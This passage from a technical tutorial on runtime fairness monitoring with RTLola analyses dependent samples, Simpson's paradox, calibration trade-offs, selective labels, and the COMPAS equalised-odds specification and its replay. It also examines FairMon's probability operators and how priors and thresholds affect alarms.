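It fails when places are limited. Suppose 24 students apply for a seminar with 12 places, and the university draws lots. Each student has a 50% chance, but once we know that one particular student got in, everyone else's chance drops to 11 in 23, or 48%. If the university admits students in order of application instead, the first twelve are certain to get in and the others have no chance.

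Strictly, then, all the applications to one seminar belong to a single trial, so a university with three seminars provides three samples instead of 72. If some students apply to two seminars, the third condition on the relation also merges the trials for those seminars, and the whole university can become one trial. *Runtime Verification for Algorithmic Fairness* (Wagenpfeil, 2023), the thesis that preceded the RTLola papers, rules out this merging by assuming that each student applies once, to one seminar, but its specifications still count every student as a sample.

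How much this matters depends on how the university chooses. If it draws lots among equal numbers of women and men, the gap between their admission rates has a standard deviation of 0.209, compared with 0.204 if the 24 decisions were independent, so ignoring the dependence does almost no harm. If it admits applicants in order of arrival, one late announcement to a group could shut out most of its members, and their rejections would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

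Repeat screenings cause a different problem. Grouping by defendant number puts two screenings of the same person into one trial, and Ŷ is 1 if either score is HIGH. If each screening independently has a 30% chance of a HIGH score, a person with two screenings has a 51% chance of Ŷ = 1. A group that the courts screen more often will seem more likely to get a HIGH score, even if the tool scores every screening the same way.

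Making each screening its own trial avoids this but can count the same person several times. If 200 people appear five times each and always get the same score, the log has 1,000 screenings but only as much evidence as 200, and an error bound based on 1,000 samples is too narrow by a factor of about 2.2. Counting only each person's first screening is safer but discards some data. Comparing the number of screenings with the number of distinct defendants shows whether anyone was screened more than once.

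A monitor can also estimate fairness without assuming that cases are independent. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) models the system as a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The monitor reads only part of each state, such as a loan applicant's group but not the credit score. The method requires that the chain has settled into its long-run behaviour and that someone knows an upper limit on its mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the starting point stops mattering. For a simple rate, the number of observations needed is the number given by the standard bound for independent samples, multiplied by nine times the mixing time, so a mixing time of 10 steps means 90 times as many observations.

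Collecting more data can't overcome every kind of dependence. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. If somebody picks a coin at random before every toss, about half the tosses will be heads. If somebody picks once and keeps tossing that coin, the log will show a strong bias however long it gets and contain no information about the other coin.

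### Decisions now or outcomes later

A monitor can check equalised odds only once outcomes are known, and the delay can be much longer than the two years for COMPAS. Bargh and colleagues imagine a bank whose software predicts whether applicants will repay a mortgage on time, for example within ten years. By the time the monitor could confirm the first such outcomes, the bank would probably have replaced the software.

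Demographic parity avoids the delay, but that doesn't make it the right criterion. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to jobs and university places but hard to justify for predicting re-offending. For risk scores, the choice depends on what happens to people with a HIGH score. If they get a longer sentence, the people a mistake hurts are those who would not have re-offended, and Chouldechova shows how much:

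average extra penalty = (longer penalty − shorter penalty) × gap in false positive rates

With penalties of 24 and 6 months and a gap of 0.1, people in the worse-off group who would not have re-offended serve 1.8 months more on average than their counterparts in the other group.

Some tools are meant to direct help to high-risk people. US federal courts use one of these, the PCRA, to plan supervision after conviction. With such tools, a wrong LOW score does the harm because someone who needed support doesn't get it, so the true positive rates matter more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between detention, where false positives matter most, and a screening test that leads to a second look, where missed cases may matter most.

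The writer also has to choose whether to compare groups' rates by difference or by ratio. A difference can miss a large relative disadvantage when few people get the favourable decision. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule from US employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. If a company hires 10% of men and 5% of women, the difference of 0.05 is within a threshold of 0.1, but the ratio of 50% fails the four-fifths rule.

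### Simpson's paradox

In the earlier example of a university with a hard and an easy department, the overall figures suggested a bias that neither department had. They can even point in the wrong direction. In this version, each department slightly favours women:

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20 of 80 (25%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | women, by 5 points |
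| Easy | 13 of 20 (65%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | women, by 5 points |
| Both together | 33 of 100 (33%) | 52 of 100 (52%) | men, by 19 points |

This reversal is Simpson's paradox. With ε = 0.1, a monitor for demographic parity raises an alarm, while one for conditional statistical parity, which compares women and men within each department, does not.

Demographic parity can also hold overall when admission rates differ between the sexes within each department. Suppose 50 women and 50 men apply to each of two departments. One admits 30% of the women and 50% of the men, and the other does the reverse. Both sexes have an overall rate of 40%, so demographic parity holds, but each department has a gap of 20 points. Running both specifications on the same log detects both situations. Wagenpfeil does this, and in one simulated run only the demographic parity monitor raised alarms.

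Splitting the data by department can leave some applicants out of the comparison, as a small example in the same thesis shows. Eight students apply for seminars, and two of the four women get in but only one of the four men. In computer science, one of three women and one of three men get in, so the rates are equal. Wagenpfeil concludes that the scenario is fair under conditional statistical parity. But the whole gap comes from the remaining woman, who gets in, and the remaining man, who doesn't. Each is the only applicant to their seminar, so the criterion never compares them with anyone.

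Small departments also produce false alarms. If ten departments each had ten women and ten men and decided each application by tossing a fair coin, the chance that all ten gaps stayed within 0.1 would be less than one in a thousand. Comparing within departments also hides any unfairness in how applicants came to apply there, for example if advisers steered women towards the hard department.

### Calibration against equal error rates

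In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS made unequal errors for Black and white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a HIGH score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that these claims could both be true. Northpointe's criterion was predictive parity, which requires the share of HIGH scorers who re-offend, called the positive predictive value (PPV), to be the same in each group. Calibration is similar, but it requires each individual score to correspond to the same re-offending rate in each group.

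The earlier formula splits a group's share of HIGH scores into correct ones, p × TPR, and false alarms, (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of false alarms to correct scores must be (1 − PPV) / PPV. Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates have to differ. Here is a case with 100 people in each group:

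| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Re-offended | 50, of whom 30 scored HIGH | 30, of whom 18 scored HIGH |
| Did not re-offend | 50, of whom 20 scored HIGH | 70, of whom 12 scored HIGH |
| PPV | 30/50 = 60% | 18/30 = 60% |
| TPR | 30/50 = 60% | 18/30 = 60% |
| FPR | 20/50 = 40% | 12/70 = 17% |

Lowering group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping its PPV at 60% would cut its true positive rate to 26%, so the tool would miss about three quarters of the group's re-offenders. Raising group B's false positive rate to 40% with its PPV unchanged would require a true positive rate of 140%, which is impossible.

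In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants re-offended, against 39% of white defendants. If PPV and TPR are equal for both groups, the formula gives Black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times that of white defendants. ProPublica found that it was nearly twice as high.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities. They require calibration, the same average score y for re-offenders in both groups, and the same average score x for everyone else. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

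p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, or (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this with the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. Demographic parity conflicts with equal error rates, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that it conflicts with calibration too.

These results are about exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but "nearly" can be a loose requirement. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports tests on 18 real datasets in which many models roughly satisfied the conflicting criteria at once. Under the formula, a tool with the Broward base rates could have PPVs of 63% and 57%, true positive rates of 57% and 63%, and false positive rates of 35% and 30%, so every gap would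 be below 0.1. But at ε = 0.02, a tool of about that accuracy would always set off at least one alarm. It therefore makes sense to put the base rates into the formula before writing triggers for several criteria.

### What the log leaves out

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so its log has outcomes only for accepted applicants. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the bank accepts, and in such a log it is 100% in every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal-opportunity gap among accepted applicants is therefore always zero. A monitor checking that gap would never raise an alarm, however unfair the bank was. A true positive rate of exactly 100% in every group indicates this problem. Demographic parity doesn't have it. *From Biased Selective Labels to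 Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with selectively observed outcomes, including hiring, child welfare and medical testing.

Lenders often estimate whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, a practice known in the industry as "reject inference" (*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021). These estimates introduce their own bias. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In each group, it accepts 50 applicants, of whom 40 repay, and refuses 50, of whom 20 would have repaid. The true positive rate is 40/60, or 67%, in both groups. If the model estimates that 30 of the refused applicants in one group would have repaid and only 10 in the other, the calculated rates become 57% and 80%. This 23-point gap comes entirely from the estimates, and errors in the other direction could hide a real gap. The algorithm of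 Valdrighi and colleagues encourages the lender to accept some applicants it would otherwise refuse, because their outcomes help to correct the model.

Risk scores have a related problem when a HIGH score leads to jail, because people in custody have little opportunity to re-offend. Suppose that in group A of the PPV table, the court jails 20 HIGH scorers for the full two years, and that 12 of them would otherwise have re-offended. The log then counts those 12 as false positives, which raises the false positive rate from 40% to 52%. Anyone with custody dates can check for this and count the two years from release. The log also records new arrests rather than new offences, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, it overstates that group's base rate.

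Group membership may be missing as well. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), data protection law can prevent organisations from collecting it, and estimating fairness without it is very difficult. Some organisations may guess the group from names or addresses instead. If two groups are the same size and 10% of the guesses are wrong at random, the measured gap shrinks by a fifth, so a real gap of 0.12 appears as 0.096, which is below a threshold of 0.1. Asking a small sample of people for their group gives an estimate of the error rate.

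If some people decline to state their group, the specification can treat "not stated" as a separate group. A very different rate in that group suggests that the labels are not missing at random and that leaving those people out would distort the comparison. If the organisation collects group data, the monitor has to keep it private.

People who never applied are the hardest gap to notice because they have no rows in the data. Their absence can bias the result in either direction. Suppose 40% of women and 40% of men are strong candidates, and a company hires 50% of strong candidates and 10% of the rest. Both groups then have a hiring rate of 26%. If a hostile job advert puts off all the women except the strong candidates, the women's rate rises to 50%, and the monitor reports a bias in their favour. If the advert puts off the same share of strong and weak women, the rates stay the same and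 the monitor reports no bias.

A count of applicants per group can reveal a sudden drop, but not a shortage that existed from the start. To detect such a shortage, the company has to compare its applicants with outside figures, such as the number of qualified people in the area. Audit studies, in which researchers typically send out matched applications that differ only in the applicant's group, are another check on hiring data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

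## Writing the specification: equalised odds for a recidivism score

Most people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, fill in a questionnaire. COMPAS turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10, which the county uses mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

The news organisation ProPublica got two years of these scores through a public records request. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 18,610 people were scored in 2013 and 2014, of whom 11,757 were awaiting trial. The journalists then searched the county's criminal records up to 1 April 2016 for new offences by those 11,757 people, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates.

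Baumeister and colleagues converted this data into a chronological log and replayed it through an RTLola monitor, as if the monitor had been running alongside COMPAS from the start. The re-offences in the log come from ProPublica's journalists, who matched court records to scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. A live monitor would need somebody to do the same matching every day, because COMPAS doesn't record what defendants do after their screening.

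The specification has three layers. The first follows each defendant until the case is complete, the second counts the completed cases in each group, and the third is a trigger that compares the groups. Baumeister and colleagues use the same pattern for hiring and university admissions. For COMPAS, they print only the half of equalised odds that compares true positive rates. The code below keeps their logic but gives the streams plainer names and leaves out conversions between number types.

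### Following each defendant for 730 days

The monitor reads four input streams: `event`, `id`, `group` and `score`. A screening fills all four. A re-offence fills only `event` and `id`.

```
output days(i)
  spawn with id
  eval @Global(1d) with days(i).last(or: 0) + 1
  close when days(i) == 730

output reoffended(i)
  spawn with id
  eval when id == i with event == "RECIDIVISM"
  close @Global(1d) when days(i).hold(or: 0) == 730

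output tp_case(i, g, s)
  spawn with (id, group, score)
  eval @Global(1d)
    when days(i).hold(or: 0) == 730
      && reoffended(i).aggregate(over: 730d, using: exists)
    with s > 6
  close @Global(1d) when days(i).hold(or: 0) == 730
```

The stream `days(i)` goes up by one every midnight after defendant i first appears and stops at 730. It includes days in custody, which ProPublica didn't count towards the two years.

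The stream `reoffended(i)` gets a value at every event about defendant i, true for a re-offence and false for a screening. A re-offence row does not include the defendant's group, but the defendant's number is enough to match the row to the right instance.

Each instance of `tp_case`, such as `tp_case(1, B, 3)`, stores the group and the score in its parameters for as long as it exists. It does nothing until day 730, when it checks whether the defendant re-offended at any point in the whole period. If so, it produces a single value, which is true for a HIGH score and false otherwise. If not, it produces nothing. The instance closes after the check in both cases.

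Here, HIGH means a score above 6. Baumeister and colleagues attribute this cut-off to ProPublica, but ProPublica counted every score above "low" (5 or higher) as higher risk, and then repeated the test counting only scores of 8 to 10. The cut-off used here matches neither and splits the medium band (5 to 7).

### Counting by group

```
output reoffenders(g)
  spawn with group
  eval @Global(1d) with reoffenders(g).last(or: 100)
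    + tp_case.aggregate(over_instances: All(i, h, s => h == g),
                        using: count)

output flagged(g)
  spawn with group
  eval @Global(1d) with flagged(g).last(or: 50)
    + tp_case.aggregate(over_instances: All(i, h, s => h == g),
                        using: sum)

output tpr(g)
  spawn with group
  eval when reoffenders(g) != 0
    with flagged(g) / reoffenders(g)
```

Every midnight, `reoffenders(g)` adds the number of cases from group g that have just produced a value, and `flagged(g)` adds the number of those cases whose value was true. The expression in brackets after `All` selects the instances whose group is g. Dividing `flagged(g)` by `reoffenders(g)` gives the group's true positive rate.

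The `close` line in `tp_case` saves memory and prevents repeat counting. `All` reads the latest value of every instance that still exists, so a finished case left open would be counted again every midnight. Deleting the line to keep old cases for inspection would therefore make the counts wrong. Aggregating over `fresh` instances would avoid this problem.

The specification starts each group's counters at 100 re-offenders, 50 of them rated HIGH. These fictitious cases encode a prior of 0.5 with a weight of 100, and they stop the first few real cases from changing the rate sharply. They also keep the denominator in `tpr` above zero, so its check for division by zero would matter only if somebody set the weight to zero.

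The trigger from the hiring example, applied to `tpr`, raises an alarm if the largest and smallest rates differ by more than 0.1.

For the false positive half, the writer copies `tp_case` and the counters, then negates one condition so that a case produces a value on day 730 only if the defendant did not re-offend. The trigger must then check both differences.

### Two defendants

Take persons 0 and 1 from the log of January 2013, and suppose their scores were 8 and 3.

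| | Person 1 (group B, score 3) | Person 0 (group A, score 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2013 | The screening creates `days(1)`, `reoffended(1)` and `tp_case(1, B, 3)` | The screening creates `days(0)`, `reoffended(0)` and `tp_case(0, A, 8)` |
| 3 January 2013 | `reoffended(1)` becomes true | No event |
| First midnight of 2 January 2015 | `days(1)` reaches 730 and `tp_case(1, B, 3)` is false | `days(0)` reaches 730 and `tp_case(0, A, 8)` produces nothing |
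| True positive count | Group B goes from 50 of 100 to 50 of 101 | Group A stays at 50 of 100 |
| False positive count | Group B stays at 50 of 100 | Group A goes from 50 of 100 to 51 of 101 |

Each person changes one rate for one group by half a percentage point. Person 1 re-offended within a day, and the monitor had this information within a day, but it counts the case only after two years.

### A defendant with two different scores

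Suppose defendant 7, in group A, gets a score of 5 on day 0. The police arrest the defendant for a new offence on day 100, and a second screening on day 101 gives a score of 8. The defendant commits no further offence.

The second screening creates a new case, because `tp_case` has the score among its parameters and (7, A, 8) differs from (7, A, 5). It doesn't restart `days(7)`, which already exists. On day 730 the re-offence of day 100 is in the window for both cases, and both produce a value. The monitor therefore adds two re-offenders to group A, one of them rated HIGH.

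| Way of counting | Re-offenders added | Of these, rated HIGH |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the 2025 paper, one trial per defendant | 1 | 1 |
| Specification in the 2025 paper | 2 | 1 |
| One trial per screening | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the right count: the score of 5 missed a re-offence, and the score of 8 predicted one that never came.

The specification instead counts the score of 8 as a correct prediction of an offence that had already happened, and the half that checks false positives never records it as an error.

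This sequence is normal because an arrest leads to a screening. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that 69% of the defendants took the questionnaire on the day they went to jail or the day after. If the police re-arrest one group more often, that group gets more of these undeserved correct predictions. If the second score had also been 5, the monitor would have counted the defendant once, so a person's weight depends on whether their score changed.

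The unconditional `spawn with id` reintroduces the earlier problem with the person who re-offended on day 1,100, ten days before a second screening. The instances from day 0 have already closed, so the re-offence creates new ones, and on day 1,830 the monitor wrongly counts the re-offence as following the second screening.

Both errors disappear if each screening has its own number and the per-defendant streams use it as a parameter:

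```
output days(i, n)
  spawn with (id, screening_no) when event == "SCREEN"
```

With the same change to `reoffended` and `tp_case`, a re-offence updates every open screening of that defendant and does not affect screenings that start later. Several screenings of one person are still not independent samples.

The replay may have avoided these problems if its log had one screening per person. A live feed would contain both repeat screenings and other scores. ProPublica notes that each pretrial defendant received at least three scores, for the risks of re-offending, violence and failing to appear in court. If the feed sent all three as screening events, the specification could count one visit as three cases.

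### The replay

For the replay, Baumeister and colleagues checked both halves of equalised odds for every combination of groups, with a prior of 0.5, a weight of 100 and a threshold of 0.1. The monitor gave no verdict for two years. Less than a month after the first cases were complete, it detected a violation between African-American and European-American defendants, as their false positive rates quickly diverged. The gap then stayed far above the threshold.

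Rough arithmetic from the published figures gives a similar time. In ProPublica's two-year data, 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not re-offend had a higher-risk score, against 23% of the 1,488 white ones. Their screenings fall within 455 days, so about 3.9 Black and 3.3 white defendants a day would complete two years without re-offending. After 29 days the monitor would have counted about 115 and 95 of them:

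- Black defendants: (50 + 52) / (100 + 115) = 47%
- white defendants: (50 + 22) / (100 + 95) = 37%

That is just enough for an alarm. But these rates use ProPublica's cut-off, which counts scores of 5 and up as HIGH. When only scores of 8 to 10 count as HIGH, the false positive rates were 16% and 5%, and the same calculation gives a gap of about 0.10, right on the threshold, even after all 455 days of cases. The published rates don't show how soon an alarm would come if scores above 6 counted as HIGH. Because the cut-off can determine whether there is an alarm at all, anyone who copies the specification should treat the 6 as an adjustable setting.

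According to Barenstein, the screenings run from 1 January 2013 to 31 December 2014. The first defendant's calendar reaches day 730 as 1 January 2015 begins, so the monitor could give its first verdict only after the last recorded screening, and the alarm came some weeks later. Monitoring therefore could not have prevented any unfair predictions in this log, although Baumeister and colleagues conclude from the experiment that it can detect unfairness early and so reduce the number of such predictions.

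They reply that such tools stay in use for a long time, so a two-year wait for a verdict matters comparatively little. This reply has some merit. ProPublica's search of the court records ran until 1 April 2016, 14 months after the end of January 2015. At the earlier pace of about 490 pretrial defendants a month, the county would have screened nearly 6,900 more people in those 14 months. The reply is weaker for software that changes often, because every verdict concerns scores that are at least two years old. If a vendor replaced its model every 18 months, each alarm about false positives would concern a model no longer in use.

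### What has to wait two years

The 2025 specification delays both the true and false positive rates until day 730, but only the false positive rate needs the delay, because it requires defendants who have gone two years without re-offending. The true positive rate requires only people who did re-offend, and the monitor can record each re-offence as soon as the event arrives.

Counting re-offences immediately would have made a large difference in Broward County. With ProPublica's cut-off, 72% of Black re-offenders and 52% of white re-offenders had a higher-risk score. If each group's true positive rate starts at 50 in 100, the gap between the rates passes 0.1 after about 100 Black and 48 white re-offenders. If re-offences fall evenly over the two years after a screening, the log would contain that many by about August 2013, with roughly two thirds of the screenings still to come. This date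 is an estimate, but an error of several months wouldn't change the conclusion.

The earliest re-offenders may not be typical. People who re-offend within weeks may have higher scores than those who take a year and a half, and the difference may vary between groups. In Barenstein's data, 62% of re-offenders screened after 1 April 2014, whom ProPublica could follow for less than two years, had a higher-risk score, compared with 63% of those screened earlier. This is somewhat reassuring, but the people screened later still had between 15 and 24 months to re-offend, so the figures don't rule out a bias in the first few months of monitoring.

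Counting re-offences as soon as they arrive is also safe only for rates calculated over re-offenders alone. Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept 998 re-offenders screened after 1 April 2014 while dropping everyone else screened after that date. This raised the two-year re-offending rate from 36% to 45%, and the share of people with higher-risk scores who re-offended from 52% to 61%. The true and false positive rates hardly moved. The base rates in ProPublica's data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, fall to 43% and 30% after the correction. A monitor for predictive parity would make the same mistake continuously if it counted re-offenders on arrival but waited two years to count people who did not re-offend.

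For false positives, the writer can shorten the wait by replacing 730 with 180 throughout, which would give a first verdict on 30 June 2013. However, some people who re-offend in month seven or month twenty would then count as false alarms, and COMPAS scores aren't presented as predictions for the first six months. A gap in the six-month results is a reason to look more closely, and the two-year version can run alongside the six-month one.

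### The probability operators

Much of the specification is bookkeeping, and Baumeister and colleagues say that even experts easily make mistakes when writing it. For *FairMon*, their 2026 tool with a graphical interface, they extended RTLola with a value type and a set of operators that do the counting.

The type `Prob` holds a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor reports an error at runtime if a value falls outside that range. Suppose someone swaps the two starting counts in the COMPAS specification, so that each group begins with 100 HIGH scores among 50 re-offenders. With ordinary decimal numbers, every group would start with a true positive rate of 2.0, the gap between groups would be zero, and the monitor would report nothing. With `Prob`, the monitor reports an error immediately because 2.0 is out of range.

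The operator `prob` estimates a probability from the events so far. It has several forms:

| Written | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| `hired.prob(given: c)` | the share of hires among all events for which c is true |
| `hired.prob(given: c, over: 30d)` | the same share over the last 30 days |
| `hired.prob(given: c, prior: 0.5, confidence: 100)` | the same share, starting from a prior of 0.5 with a weight of 100 |
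| `s.prob(of: a, given: b)` | among the instances of stream s that satisfy b, the share that satisfy a |

The keyword `confidence` sets the prior weight, not a confidence level. A writer can combine it with a window. The form in the last row counts instances instead of events, which suits a stream with one instance per person.

If `hired` and `woman` are true-or-false inputs, demographic parity takes one line:

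```
trigger abs(hired.prob(given: woman) - hired.prob(given: !woman)) > 0.1
```

Equalised odds needs two such comparisons, one among people with the outcome and one among people without it. Baumeister and colleagues print a single line for this. The formula above that line concerns people who re-offended, but the line selects people who did not, so it checks false positive rates. Example 3 of the 2025 paper has the reverse slip, since its "FPR part" concerns people who re-offended. A reader who trusted the labels could check the same half of equalised odds twice. Reading the condition after `given` is the surest way to tell which rate a line computes.

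### Is the short version the same monitor?

With the operators, the COMPAS specification for true positive rates shrinks from 30 lines to 13, and from seven output streams to three. These are its two main streams, again with plainer names:

```
output person(p)
  spawn with id when event == "SCORE"
  eval when p == id with (score, group)
  close @Local(2y)

output tpr(g)
  spawn with group
  eval when event == "RECIDIVISM"
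    with prob(of: person(id).0.hold(or: 0) > 6,
              given: person(id).1.hold(or: "") == g)
```

The stream `person` stores each defendant's score and group as a pair, and `.0` and `.1` select them. When a re-offence arrives, `tpr` looks up the pair and updates the rate of the defendant's group. If the two years are over, the instance no longer exists, so `hold` returns an empty string and the re-offence counts for no group. The third stream computes the largest difference between the groups' rates, and a trigger compares it with 0.1.

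Baumeister and colleagues say that this expresses the same behaviour more concisely. As printed, it behaves differently in several ways:

| | 2025 specification | 2026 specification |
|---|---|---|
| When a re-offence counts | 730 days after the first screening | at once |
| Starting counts | 50 of 100 | none |
| Someone who re-offends three times in two years | counts once | counts three times |
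| Someone with two different scores | both scores count | each re-offence counts with the latest score before it |

The new timing is an improvement, since there is no need to delay counting true positives. The handling of repeat screenings is also better, and the monitor now correctly counts defendant 7 as one re-offender with a score of 5. However, `person(7)` closes two years after the first screening. If this defendant had a second screening on day 700 and re-offended on day 740, the monitor would still miss the re-offence.

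Omitting the prior is a step back, because the first re-offender in a group sets that group's rate to either zero or 100%. If COMPAS gave a HIGH score to 60% of re-offenders in both groups, there would still be a 48% chance that the first re-offender from one group had a HIGH score and the first from the other did not. The monitor would then report a gap of 100 percentage points. Adding `prior: 0.5, confidence: 100` to the call of `prob` would fix this.

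Counting the same person several times is harder to fix. Each re-offence enters the estimate as a new sample, so a few people with many arrests can dominate a small group's rate, and the samples are no longer independent. The specification writer has to add a condition that counts only the first re-offence after each screening.

The short version also can't produce the false positive rate, the other half of equalised odds, by negating a condition. It computes `tpr` when a re-offence arrives, but no event arrives when somebody has gone two years without re-offending. The writer still needs something like the calendar stream from 2025 to detect that, which makes a complete specification longer than 13 lines. Most of the shortening would come from the operator replacing the counters and the division.

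Copying the code can cause two problems. The appendix of the *FairMon* paper prints the specification twice, and the copy in the COMPAS section reads the defendant's group without `hold`, although the group has no value on a re-offence row. The copy above, which appears under a heading about content languages, avoids this. Both copies wait for an event named "SCORE", but the 2025 paper names it "SCREEN". With a log in that older format, `person` would never get an instance, no re-offence would count for any group, and the monitor would never find a gap.

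## Setting the prior, the window and the threshold

The 2025 COMPAS specification uses a prior of 0.5 with a weight of 100, and a threshold of 0.1. These three settings determine how soon the monitor raises an alarm and how often its alarms are false. A specification writer who measures rates over a window also has to choose the window's length.

### Damping the first decisions

To keep the first few cases from swinging a group's rate between zero and 100%, Baumeister and colleagues use this estimate:

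estimate = (hits + γκ) / (samples + κ)

For the hiring rate of women, the samples are the decisions on women and the hits are the women hired. The prior γ is the rate assumed before any data arrive, and the prior weight κ is the number of imaginary samples that γ counts for. The result is a maximum a posteriori estimate, the most probable rate given the data and the prior.

The estimate is a weighted average of the observed rate and the prior. The weight of the observed rate is samples / (samples + κ). With κ = 24, this weight is 20% after 6 samples, 50% after 24, and 90% after 216.

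If two groups have the same prior and the same number of samples n, the prior cancels out when the monitor subtracts one estimate from the other:

estimated gap = observed gap × n / (n + κ)

Because of the prior, the monitor raises an alarm only when the observed gap exceeds ε × (1 + κ/n), a threshold that falls as data arrive. With κ = 24 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.34 after ten decisions per group, 0.2 after 24 and 0.11 after 240.

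### When the hiring monitor should go off

Baumeister and colleagues tested these settings on a simulated company with no fixed number of jobs. The unfair version of the company hires 50% of men and 20% of women, and the fair version hires 50% of both. They set the prior to 0.5, its weight to 24 and the threshold to 0.1.

In the unfair version, the men's estimate stays at 0.5 on average, because their true rate equals the prior. After n decisions on women, the women's estimate is on average (0.2n + 12) / (n + 24), so the average gap is

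0.5 − (0.2n + 12) / (n + 24) = 0.3n / (n + 24)

This reaches 0.1 at n = 12 and crosses the threshold at the next decision. If half the applicants are women, the alarm should come after about 25 decisions in total.

In the published run, steady alarms began only around time 85, most likely because applicants had to wait for their decisions. In Wagenpfeil's generator for job applications, one person applies at each time step and gets a decision between 1 and 100 steps later. About T(T − 1)/200 decisions have arrived by time T, which is 24 by time 70 and 36 by time 85. If the 2025 run used this generator, the average gap would have reached the threshold around time 70.

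Chance can explain the remaining 15 steps. With 18 decisions on each sex, the gap would exceed the threshold in only a little more than 60% of runs. If every applicant had received an immediate verdict, there would have been about 42 decisions on women by time 85, and the gap would still have been below the threshold in fewer than one run in ten.

The monitor raised no alarm for the fair company in the published run. Baumeister and colleagues credit the prior for this, but a prior weight of κ = 24 doesn't guarantee it. Chance differences have the most effect when the number of real samples per group is close to κ, because the prior suppresses them earlier and they average out later. When the fair company has made 24 decisions on each sex, its gap is over the threshold about one time in five. The chance of at least one false alarm during the run is higher, because the monitor checks after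 every decision.

A larger κ reduces these false alarms but delays real ones. If the true gap is Δ, the average estimate passes the threshold ε after κε / (Δ − ε) samples per group. The table uses ε = 0.1, and the fair system has a rate of 0.5 in both groups.

| Prior weight κ | Chance that a fair system is over the threshold with about κ samples per group | Samples per group to detect a gap of 0.3 | Samples per group to detect a gap of 0.15 |
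|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20% | 12 | 48 |
| 54 | 4% | 27 | 108 |
| 100 | under 1% | 50 | 200 |

### How the prior can cause a false alarm

The prior cancels out only when the groups are the same size. Suppose a company hires 10% of applicants in both groups and has decided on 1,000 people from group A and 50 from group B. With a prior of 0.5 and a weight of 100, the estimates are:

- group A: (100 + 50) / (1,000 + 100) = 0.136
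- group B: (5 + 50) / (50 + 100) = 0.367

The company treats both groups alike, but the monitor reports a gap of 0.23 because the prior has pulled the smaller group's estimate much further towards 0.5 than the larger group's. If applicants keep arriving in the same ratio of 20 to 1, the false alarm will last until group B has about 275 decisions and group A has 5,500.

The same settings can hide a real disadvantage. If the company hires 30% of group A and still 10% of group B, the estimates are 0.318 and 0.367. The monitor raises no alarm, and its figures show group B slightly ahead.

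When both groups have the true rate r, the prior alone adds this much to the difference between them:

(γ − r) × (κ / (n_B + κ) − κ / (n_A + κ))

This is zero if the prior equals the true rate. The simplest remedy is therefore to take γ from past records instead of using 0.5 by default. With a prior of 0.1, both estimates in the first example are exactly 0.1. But a fixed prior goes out of date if the company starts hiring more or fewer people overall.

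Baumeister and colleagues allow the prior to be a function of the stream, so the monitor can keep it up to date. One natural choice is the hiring rate of all applicants together, which the first hiring specification computed as `rate`. If `hires(g)` and `decisions(g)` hold each group's real counts, the estimate becomes:

```
output estimate(g)
  spawn with group
  eval @Global(1d)
    with (hires(g).hold(or: 0.0) + 100.0 * rate.hold(or: 0.5))
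         / (decisions(g).hold(or: 0.0) + 100.0)
```

Until a new group's own data show otherwise, the monitor now assumes that the company treats that group like everyone else. The prior can no longer create a gap between groups with equal rates, but the monitor still needs about 50 decisions about a small group before a gap of 0.3 becomes visible.

Baumeister and colleagues suggest a different prior for university seminars, the number of places divided by the number of applicants. Wagenpfeil's version counts only applicants who already have a decision. With 36 places, the prior is 1 for the first 36 decisions and then falls, reaching 0.36 after 100. This prior suits a university that admits students in order of arrival. If the university draws lots among 100 applicants, each has a 0.36 chance from the start, and a prior of 1 is far too high. With a weight of 54, and 13 women and 7 men among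 the first 20 decisions, this error alone produces a gap of 0.05, half the usual threshold.

A monitor with a moving prior also has to update every group's estimate at the same time. In Wagenpfeil's specification, the monitor updates the women's estimate only when a woman gets a decision, and the men's only when a man does. Between the 40th and the 43rd decision, the prior falls from 0.90 to 0.84. If all three new decisions concern women, the men's estimate still uses the old prior, and with about 20 decisions on each sex this shifts the gap by nearly 0.05. The code above avoids the problem by recomputing every group's estimate at midnight.

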